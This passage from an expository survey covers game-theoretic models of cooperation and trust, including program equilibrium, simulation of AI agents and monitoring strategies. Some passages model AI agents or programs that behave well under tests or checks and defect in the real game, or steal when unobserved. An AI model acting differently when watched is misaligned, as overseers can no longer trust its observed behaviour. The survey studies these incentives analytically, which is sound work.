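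Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to follow it, in some cases under threat of punishment. The same person may therefore cooperate in one group and defect in another, even when the monetary payoffs are identical. This fits ordinary experience, but a modeller has to know which norm the players think applies before using the formula to predict their behaviour.

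### Partly Kantian preferences

"What if everybody did that?" is a familiar reproach, and Kant made a principle of it. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, turned it into a utility function. Let π(x, y) be the payoff from doing x when the other player does y. The utility of doing x is then

U(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where κ, the degree of morality, is between 0 and 1. The first term is the player's actual payoff, and the second is what the player would get if the other did the same. With κ = 0 the player is selfish, and with κ = 1 the player ignores what the other is actually doing.

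If the partner stays silent, a prisoner gets −1 by staying silent and −3κ by testifying. If the partner testifies, silence gives −4 + 3κ and testifying gives −3. Silence is better in both cases if κ is above 1/3. Grim trigger needed a discount factor of at least 1/3 in the same game. The thresholds match because both conditions compare R with a weighted average of T and P, in which the weight on P is κ in this model and δ for grim trigger.

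Other payoffs can produce partial cooperation. In Alger and Weibull's example, T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. Players with κ up to 1/4 always defect, and those with κ of at least 2/3 always cooperate. Those in between randomise, cooperating with probability 2/3 when κ = 1/2.

Binmore thinks Kant's principle rests on a mistake, which he explains with his childhood reply to his mother's version of it: "I am not everybody; I am just me." This is a good answer to anyone who thinks their own restraint will make others show restraint. Alger and Weibull's player doesn't believe this. The parameter κ expresses the player's preference, and the player's beliefs about what the other will do can be perfectly accurate.

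The formula has less effect in the trust game with payoffs of 10, 15, 8 and 22. Suppose that players are equally likely to be trustor or trustee. If everyone trusted and everyone exploited, the average payoff would be (8 + 22)/2 = 15, the same as if everyone trusted and honoured trust. The Kantian term is therefore the same whether the trustee exploits or honours trust, so a trustee with any κ below 1 exploits.

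Alger and Weibull also asked which preferences would survive if evolution rewarded only material payoffs. They modelled a large population whose members meet in pairs and cannot see each other's preferences. The answer depends on how much more likely individuals are to meet their own type than chance would predict. They call this the index of assortativity, σ. It is 0 if everyone meets at random and 1/2 between siblings.

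Suppose the residents of a population do x and a rare mutant type does y. A mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and otherwise meets a resident, so its average payoff is (1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y). This is the utility function above with κ = σ. Residents with that degree of morality therefore already choose the action that would earn a mutant the most, so no mutant can gain by acting differently. Under some technical conditions, Alger and Weibull prove that these preferences are evolutionarily stable and that preferences leading to different behaviour are not.

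For the prisoners' payoffs, evolution therefore favours silence if σ is above 1/3. Siblings would cooperate, but people who meet at random would testify.

### Can others exploit such agents?

The table shows when a prisoner with each kind of preference stays silent. For guilt, q is how strongly the prisoner thinks the partner was counting on silence.

| Preference | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
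|---|---|---|
| Kuipers's bonus | b > 1/2 | b > 1/2 |
| Altruism | w > 1/3 | w > 1/3 |
| Partly Kantian | κ > 1/3 | κ > 1/3 |
| Guilt aversion | gq > 1/3 | gq > 1/3 |
| Inequity aversion | β > 1/4 | Never |
| Norm-based utility | k > 1/3 | Never |

A prisoner with Kuipers's bonus stays silent even when certain that the partner will testify. The partner goes free and the prisoner serves four years, and the same thing will happen next time. Altruists and Kantians with large enough weights are equally easy to exploit. Inequity-averse and norm-following prisoners testify when they expect the partner to testify, so they are exploited only when they wrongly expect the partner to stay silent. But they need to trust each other to cooperate, and two who suspect each other will both testify and serve three years. Two prisoners with Kuipers's bonus avoid this outcome because they both stay silent regardless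 of what they expect.

Guilt-averse agents are vulnerable in a different way. They may stay silent to avoid disappointing a partner who is counting on their silence, even if that partner testifies. Any partner who can convincingly fake this expectation can exploit them.

Exploitation also affects whether anyone would build such agents. Suppose two owners each design a machine to play the prisoners' game for them, and neither can inspect the other's machine. If both owners want only to avoid jail, each does better by leaving out Kuipers's bonus, whatever the other does, so both leave it out and serve three years. The choice of utilities is then itself a Prisoner's Dilemma between the owners, and the bonus solves the problem only if they value trustworthiness themselves or someone else requires it of them.

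### Who sets the weights, and who can see them?

A designer has to supply Kuipers's bonus and must know in advance how large the temptations will be. For people, researchers try to infer the weights from behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. To match the results, they assumed an α of 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.5 for another 30 per cent, 1 for a further 30 per cent and 4 for the remaining 10 per cent. They also inferred that the roughly 40 per cent of proposers who offer equal shares have a β above 1/2.

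If those figures are right, about 40 per cent of trustees would honour trust in the game with payoffs of 10, 15, 8 and 22. A trustor who cares only about money should trust them, since that requires only 29 per cent to honour trust, but a trustor with α = 1/2 should not, since the requirement rises to 64 per cent.

The figures are open to doubt, however. Binmore repeats Avner Shaked's objection that the ultimatum data only restrict the weights to ranges, so Fehr and Schmidt had to use other information to pick values within them. Binmore thinks inexperienced players follow habits that suit the repeated games of everyday life, rather than maximising any utility function. A later section describes the experiments. Alger and Weibull's theory has the advantage that σ fixes the weight, although someone still has to measure σ.

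Even correct weights help a trustor only if the trustor knows something about them. The economist Robert Frank has argued that people reveal their dispositions through involuntary expressions, and Gauthier's theory relies on a similar idea. Binmore calls this the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and says any newspaper contains plenty of examples of successful deceit. This is a strong objection to the claim that dispositions are always visible, but it matters less to a trustor who needs only a rough idea of how common trustworthy people are.

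Edalat and Hossein Ghorban make the weight private from the start. Each player has a prosocial coefficient θ, between 0 and 1, which the other cannot see. The player's utility is (1 − θ) times the payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma plus θ times a social payoff, which is higher for cooperating than for defecting. If defecting gains a player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the social payoff is 0 for cooperating and −4 for defecting, a player cooperates when 4θ > 1 − θ, or θ > 1/5. The partner can only estimate what proportion of people have a θ above that threshold.

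Keeping preferences secret also affects whether that proportion can last. According to Alger and Weibull, evolution in many earlier models favours preferences other than selfishness when players know each other's preferences, because this knowledge can change how they behave. For example, a firm can gain by paying its manager for sales as well as profits if rival managers know about the contract. If preferences are private and people meet at random, σ is 0, and Alger and Weibull's theorem implies that evolution favours players who maximise only their own payoff.

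## Agents that can read, simulate or resemble one another

A prisoner with Kuipers's bonus stays silent with every partner, including those who testify. An agent that could tell in advance which partners would also stay silent could cooperate only with them, and might not need the bonus. People can sometimes judge each other's character, and a program may be able to read another program's code, run a copy of it, or know that it is facing a copy of itself. Each of these abilities can make cooperation possible in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, even between agents that want only to spend less time in jail.

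### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it takes to be another constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides Gauthier's argument into two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because an agent that has it gains from others who share it. The second is that it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it.

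The first step depends on how well people recognise each other. Suppose a share r of the population is constrained. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for one of its own with probability q, and then cooperates with a defector. The average payoffs are

constrained: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S)

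straightforward: P + rq(T − P).

The constrained disposition therefore pays more if

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − r)/r) × (P − S)/(R − P).

For the prisoners, the right-hand side is 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r), so p must be more than twice q if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than six times q if only a tenth are. With p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and a half-constrained population, constrained maximisers serve 2.3 years on average and straightforward maximisers serve 2.7.

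This leaves out cases where only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other and so cooperates with a partner who defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds these cases to the model. They happen not to change the prisoners' average sentence. If each prisoner independently recognises the other 80 per cent of the time, the average is 1.4 years, the same as if both succeeded together 80 per cent of the time and both failed the rest of the time.

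Franssen's more serious complaint is that the argument may work only for a single newcomer to a population whose members simply follow rules. The inequality treats r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the constrained disposition does better than straightforward maximisation only if more than a sixth of the population already has it. If nobody has it, the first to adopt it finds no one to cooperate with and sometimes falls victim to a defector. Choosing a disposition is therefore like a Stag Hunt, and a population of straightforward maximisers can stay as it is.

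Gauthier's second step has met more resistance. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that becoming trustworthy can be in someone's interest, but denies that this makes it rational to keep a promise when breaking it would pay. In his counterexample, two people on a desert island can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other's best defence is to become someone who ignores threats, because threatening such a person is pointless. But in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Ignoring threats was a good disposition to acquire, but acting on it now would kill them both, when handing over a coconut would save them.

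Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Parfit then supposes that the disposition had already saved the victim's life once, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised test is met, yet refusing is as foolish as before. If Gauthier counted only the benefits of having the disposition at the moment of acting, he would get the right answer about the coconut but not the answer he needs about promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but it may no longer help them when the time comes to keep it.

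This is a convincing objection to the claim that every trustworthy act is rational for a self-interested agent. It does not affect the inequality, which gives only the conditions under which the disposition benefits the agent. That is enough for someone who sends a program to play on their behalf, because they choose the disposition and the program carries it out.

### Programs that read each other's code

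In the last section, two owners who could not inspect each other's machines both left out Kuipers's bonus, and both machines testified. Suppose instead that each program receives the other's code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither owner can gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that stays silent if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise testifies. If both owners submit it, each serves one year. If only one does, the program testifies and the other owner serves at least three. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that Howard and McAfee had each described such a program before Moshe Tennenholtz made it the basis of program equilibrium in 2004. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which shows that programs can sustain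 in a single round any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its guaranteed minimum, much as patient players can in a repeated game.

Cooperation that depends on exactly matching code is very fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two owners who wrote the same idea in different programming languages would both go to jail for three years.

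Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. As long as everything provable in this system is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

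Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require each to wait for the other. It follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can prove X itself. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, and suppose that X has a proof. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate, and X would be true. This reasoning requires only the two programs' code, so the system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove X, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

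The same argument doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot searches only for a proof that the other program cooperates, and defects only if that search fails. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium because they cooperate with each other and neither owner gains by switching programs. An owner who switches to a program that defects against FairBot serves three years instead of one.

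FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it serves a year in jail that it could have avoided by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, such as a machine with Kuipers's bonus. An agent that cooperates with others like itself can thus still exploit more trusting agents.

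### Suspicious and generous programs

A real program cannot search forever, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, compares two programs that use such searches. DUPOC, a version of FairBot with a limited search, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two DUPOCs with long enough searches cooperate, while two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems nicer because it cooperates by default and never exploits others. The same argument applies in reverse to the CUPODs. If there were a proof that both defect, each would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

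Critch and his co-authors conjectured that DUPOC exploits CUPOD but could not prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the two must choose opposite actions when they play each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The paper gives the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

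Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that see each other only partly. They proved that if both owners can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the pure equilibria (those in which nobody randomises) have the same outcomes as in the original game, so the prisoners testify. Information about a program supports cooperation only if a program that defected would look different. For example, if the other side sees only how a program behaves in certain tests, the program's owner can make it cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

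Programs that require more confidence before cooperating need more information about their opponents. Duclaux and colleagues computed equilibria for a set of eight programs that cooperate if they are sufficiently confident of facing a suitable partner. When the programs required 50 per cent confidence, full cooperation became possible once a signal about the opponent's behaviour removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty about which program it was. When they required 80 per cent, the signal had to remove 48 per cent, and when they required certainty, it had to identify the opponent exactly. These thresholds are specific to the eight programs. Some of the outcomes also depend on an assumption about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search will fail, which is an open problem.

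### Paying to simulate the trustee

Running a program is often easier than proving something about it, but if two programs each decide by simulating the other, every simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet with ε = 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average.

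Oesterheld compares this program to Tit-for-Tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round. In the prisoners' game, cooperating adds one year to the opponent's sentence but raises the probability that Oesterheld's program cooperates by 1 − ε, and the program's cooperation shortens the opponent's sentence by three years. The opponent therefore does better by cooperating if 3(1 − ε) > 1, so 1 − ε must exceed 1/3, just as the discount factor must be at least 1/3 in the repeated game. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

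In a trust game, only the trustor needs to simulate. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice, who has savings of $100,000, and a company called Bobble, whose AI could manage them. If Bobble honours her trust, each gains $25,000. If Bobble has told its AI to steal, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank. Now suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and find out what it will do, and that the AI cannot tell whether this has happened.

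In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice and Bobble both randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If Alice always checked, Bobble would always be honest, and she could save $7,000 by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would steal. Checking costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 if Bobble steals, so she is indifferent between checking and trusting blindly when Bobble steals with probability 7 per cent. Bobble gets $25,000 from honesty, and $150,000 from stealing if Alice doesn't check, so it is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six. Alice therefore checks five times in six, and expects to gain $16,250.

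Cheaper checks do not lead to more checking, because the frequency depends only on Bobble's payoffs:

| Cost of a check | How often Alice checks | How often Bobble steals | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5/6 | 1% | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 5/6 | 7% | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 5/6 | 15% | $6,250 |

When a check costs $20,000, Alice's gain falls to zero. Bobble is then honest 80 per cent of the time, the probability that Coleman's formula requires for blind trust, 100/(100 + 25). Perret and colleagues propose measuring trust by how much an agent reduces its monitoring. The table shows a problem with this measure, because Bobble becomes much more reliable as checks get cheaper but Alice monitors it just as often.

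Simulation does not guarantee cooperation here. If Bobble steals at least 72 per cent of the time, it isn't worth paying even $7,000 to simulate Bobble, so Alice walks away and Bobble has no reason to change. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that a better equilibrium exists in almost every game where both players would gain if the trustee could make a binding commitment. In other games, simulation can help one player at the other's expense, or harm both if they can cooperate only while the simulated player keeps something private.

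These results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the trustee will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) let the trustee randomise in a way the simulation cannot predict. Alice can now lend $100,000 to Bob, who sends a robot to deal with her. If the robot cooperates, each gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. For $2,000, Alice can learn the robot's probability of cooperating but not what it will do.

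Alice breaks even on the loan if the robot cooperates with probability 100/120, or about 83 per cent, so Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than that. Alice will still lend after checking, because by then she has already spent the $2,000. But a loan that only breaks even doesn't recover the cost of the check, so she never checks. Without checks, Bob's robot would always steal, so Alice refuses to lend, just as she would if she couldn't simulate the robot.

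It also helps if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose that in a safer arrangement each gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Bob can steal only $25,000. If Alice finds that the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, she prefers the safer arrangement, and Bob's expected gain drops from about $29,000 to $12,000. So when Bob sends a robot that he hopes will pass a check, he has it cooperate 88 per cent of the time. A full loan is then worth nearly $6,000 to Alice, which covers the cost of the check. In the resulting equilibrium, 8 per cent of the time Bob sends a robot that always steals, Alice sometimes checks the robot and sometimes trusts Bob partially without checking, and both expect a profit. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never helps if the robot sees how far Alice has decided to trust it before it acts.

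### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

An agent may also know that its partner is an exact copy of itself without reading or simulating it. Suppose the two prisoners are machines running the same program in identical cells. Both will make the same choice, though each still cares only about its own sentence.

Both sides of the dispute over this case accept the expected-utility formula but use different probabilities in it. In causal decision theory, the probability of an outcome depends only on what the action would bring about. Neither prisoner can influence the other, so the probability that the copy stays silent, c, is the same for both actions. As in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, silence then has an expected utility of 3c − 4 and testifying 3c − 3, so testifying is always better by one year. In evidential decision theory, the probability of an outcome is conditional on the agent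 having chosen the action. Each prisoner's choice is conclusive evidence that its copy chooses the same, so silence has an expected utility of −1 and testifying −3.

| | Chance the copy is silent if this prisoner is silent | Chance the copy is silent if this prisoner testifies | Expected utility of silence | Expected utility of testifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, c = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
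| Causal, c = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Evidential | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The utilities are the same in every row, so an evidential agent can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma while maximising only its own expected reward, with no bonus for trustworthiness.

The prisoner need not be certain that its partner is a copy. Suppose it gives probability a to facing an exact copy, and thinks that otherwise the partner's choice is unrelated to its own. Silence takes two years off its sentence if the partner is a copy and adds one year if not, so an evidential prisoner stays silent if 2a > 1 − a, or a > 1/3. The same arithmetic gave the same threshold for Alger and Weibull's degree of morality, κ, in this game. But κ describes an agent's preferences, while a is a belief that can be mistaken.

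### Embedded equilibria

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) bases a theory of learning agents on evidential reasoning. A standard learning agent has beliefs about its surroundings but treats its own choices as separate from them. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself and all other agents. When it considers an action, it estimates which of these universes it would probably be in if it took that action. If similar agents behave alike in many of these universes, its own choice is evidence about what the others will do.

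In one of their examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. The agents give no weight to future rounds, so the threat of retaliation can't explain their cooperation. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against an unrelated partner, so an agent cooperates only when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

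Suppose α is 0.3, so that both defect at first. Since they are copies, they keep making the same choice, and this becomes evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that an unrelated partner would have defected in every round so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of facing a copy is now

α/(α + (1 − α)m),

which exceeds a half once m is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. From then on, the agents cooperate for ever. But if more than 43 per cent of unrelated partners would go on defecting indefinitely, m never falls that far and the copies defect for ever. The agents' initial beliefs therefore decide the outcome. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

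Meulemans and colleagues' main theorem about repeated games covers agents that see all past actions, know their own rewards and choose the best action by evidential reasoning. It assumes that each agent initially gives some probability to the universe it is actually in, including its own way of reasoning, and some probability to every possible course of play. The agents then come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. If an agent thinks that its choices carry no information about the others', the result reduces to an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The assumption about initial beliefs is hard to satisfy, because an agent's reasoning depends on the beliefs that must include it, but Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised agents that satisfy it.

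Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can be such an equilibrium. Each agent believes that if it had defected, the other would have defected too. Since both cooperate, neither tests this belief, so two agents with no real connection could hold it by mistake, and either could gain by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which the agents take these "what if" probabilities from a shared description of how they are related. Mutual cooperation between copies is also an embedded equilibrium, but somebody has to supply the description. As with Gauthier's disposition, cooperation is safe only if the agents can tell who really resembles them.

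### The causal theorist's reply

A defender of causal decision theory can accept all of these theorems and still deny that it is rational for a prisoner to stay silent. The prisoner's silence cannot change what the copy in the other cell does. A friend who could see into that cell would advise the prisoner to testify, whatever the copy was doing. Silence is welcome evidence that the copy is also silent, but on this view an action should be chosen only for its effects.

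The evidential theorist answers that copies who follow the friend's advice to testify serve three years each, while those who ignore it serve one. The causal theorist agrees, but says the silent prisoners are better off because of the program they share. Each would have served less time by testifying while the other stayed silent. Parfit makes the same distinction when he grants that a disposition can be worth having but denies that this makes it rational to act on it.

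Causal and evidential decision theory agree about a programmer who writes a program before it is copied for both prisoners. The programmer's choice causes both prisoners' actions, so under either theory the programmer should make them stay silent. The theories can disagree when two owners write their programs separately but reason alike. An owner who follows evidential decision theory may choose silence because the other owner probably will too, whereas one who follows causal decision theory has reason to do so only if one program can respond to the other, for example by reading its code.

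## Computer tournaments and evolutionary simulations

Programs that cannot read each other's code can still respond to each other's past moves. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit such programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on the first tournament, which had 14 entries plus a program that chose at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 rounds. *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) states that Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit-for-Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won by having the highest average score.

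Tit-for-Tat cannot outscore its partner in any match, because it defects only in reply to a defection and so never defects more often than the partner does. It still won because it earned close to 3 points a round with many different partners, while more aggressive programs drew one another into mutual defection.

The 62 entrants to the second tournament knew the results of the first, as Axelrod explains in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. This time they didn't know how long the matches would last, so they couldn't plan to defect in the last round. Tit-for-Tat won again. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to outscore its partner, and it is easy to understand.

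The entries to the second tournament survive, but the final program that ran them doesn't. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit-for-Tat, but it can break out of a run of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with partners that seem to play at random. Axelrod ran the second tournament only once, so a different entry might have won by chance.

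The other entrants also helped Tit-for-Tat. Many had designed their programs to do well against it, and the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds on average. When Knight and colleagues added as many as four newer strategies, Tit-for-Tat still won most of the tournaments. But in a tournament of 272 strategies, most of the top places went to programs that researchers had trained by computer. These programs cooperated with one another and exploited weaker ones. Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries.

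### Errors and forgiveness

One accidental defection ends mutual cooperation between two Tit-for-Tat players. They then take turns retaliating, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. All four combinations of moves are equally common in the long run, however rare the accidents are. Each player therefore averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

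Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance that any move would be flipped. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and Tit-for-Tat dropped out of the top ten. They note that the rerun is a little unfair to the entrants, who would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

Generous Tit-for-Tat is more forgiving than Tit-for-Tat because it sometimes cooperates after a defection. The version that Knight and colleagues tested does so a third of the time. Another more forgiving rule, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. If one of two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, and the low payoff then makes both return to cooperation. But the rule is easy to exploit, because it cooperates every second round with a partner that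 always defects.

### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found extortionate strategies, which force a partner to accept an unequal share of the gains. With Axelrod's payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever the partner does, the strategy's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's.

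An extortioner's partner does best by always cooperating. It then averages 1.91 a round, while the extortioner gets 3.73, more than it would from mutual cooperation. A partner that adjusts its play to raise its own score therefore ends up cooperating with a program that keeps defecting against it. A partner that recognises the extortion can refuse to cooperate, much as a player can reject an unfair offer in the ultimatum game, but this helps only if the extortioner might change its strategy in response.

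Extortion does much worse when successful strategies spread. Tit-for-Tat guarantees both players the same average score, so when it meets an extortioner both get 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Two extortioners also get 1 each. Two Tit-for-Tat players get 3 each, so they can spread through a population of extortioners once there are enough of them to meet each other often. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) gives an example with a related strategy that holds its partner's score at 2. This strategy beats Win-Stay-Lose-Shift by 2.46 to 2 in every match. But it gets only 2 against its own kind, while two Win-Stay-Lose-Shift players get 3 each, so Win-Stay-Lose-Shift eventually drives it out.

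Extortioners can still help cooperation to start. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations in which Win-Stay-Lose-Shift could not easily replace constant defectors. Extortioners score as well against defectors as defectors do, so they can replace the defectors by chance, and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift can then replace the extortioners. Extortion lasted only in populations of about ten or fewer, or when the two players came from separate populations that adapted at different speeds. In one simulation of hosts and the microbes living inside them, the slower-adapting hosts received more than 90 per cent of the gains.

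*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a laboratory study in which people knowingly played against computer programs that never changed their strategies. The people eventually cooperated about as much with an extortionate program as with a generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

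### Trust as reduced monitoring

In all these games, players learn their partners' moves without effort. Outside a tournament, this often takes work, for example when a buyer has to check whether goods are genuine. Perret and colleagues therefore impose a monitoring cost, ε, on an agent each time it checks its partner's move. Tit-for-Tat incurs this cost in every round, while agents that always cooperate or always defect never do.

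Their trusting strategy, TUC, starts as Tit-for-Tat and checks the partner's move every round. Once the partner's cooperations outnumber its defections by a threshold θ, TUC cooperates and checks only occasionally, with probability p each round. If a check reveals a defection, TUC goes back to Tit-for-Tat for the rest of the game. A strategy called TUD exploits this by cooperating until it reaches the threshold and defecting from then on.

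Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, with ε = 0.25, θ = 3 and p = 0.25, the values that Perret and colleagues mostly use. The payoffs are T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. Two TUC players each get 0.75 in each of the first three rounds, for a total of 2.25. In the other 47 rounds they average 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.9375, which adds about 44.1. Each ends with 46.3, while two Tit-for-Tat players would each end with 37.5.

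If TUC meets TUD instead, both again start with 2.25. TUC then takes four rounds on average to catch TUD defecting. In those rounds TUD gains 6 and TUC loses 2. For the remaining 43 rounds both defect, and TUC pays for a check each time, which costs it another 10.75. TUD ends with 8.25 and TUC with −10.5. (The model leaves out the cost of the check that catches TUD.)

| Partner of TUC | Partner's total | TUC's total |
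|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 46.3 |
| TUC | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| TUD | 8.25 | −10.5 |
| Always defects | 1.5 | −13 |

TUD earns a lot from each betrayal but loses the much larger gains from continued cooperation. With these payoffs, a single TUD in a population of TUC players earns less than they do if the TUC players check at least about 2 per cent of the time after reaching the threshold. Unconditional cooperators are a bigger threat to TUC because they do slightly better by never checking. If they take over, nothing stops defectors from exploiting them.

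To see which strategies last, Perret and colleagues let agents copy one another. An agent with average payoff f_A compares itself with a randomly chosen agent whose average payoff is f_B, and copies that agent's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The parameter β controls how much payoffs affect whether an agent switches strategy. At the value of 0.1 used in these simulations, a lone TUD player that compares itself with a TUC player has about a 52 per cent chance of switching to TUC, while a TUC player that compares itself with the TUD player has a 48 per cent chance of switching to TUD. These small differences add up in a population of 100. Very occasionally, an agent tries a random strategy, which then either spreads to everyone or dies out. The frequency of a strategy in the results is therefore the share of time that the whole population spends using it.

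In the Prisoner's Dilemma, TUC was the most common strategy at intermediate monitoring costs. Adding TUC and TUD to the other three strategies raised cooperation at every monitoring cost that Perret and colleagues tested. When monitoring costs were very high, constant defection became the most common strategy, but TUC remained fairly common. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020), which uses an earlier version of the model, suggests that trust is most useful in long relationships with moderate stakes. When the stakes are very high, the cost of checking every round hardly matters.

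Trust added little in the Stag Hunt, even though TUC was common there. Tit-for-Tat was enough to start cooperation, and unconditional cooperators, which lose no payoff to checking, could then take over. They are safer in this game because a player gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator.

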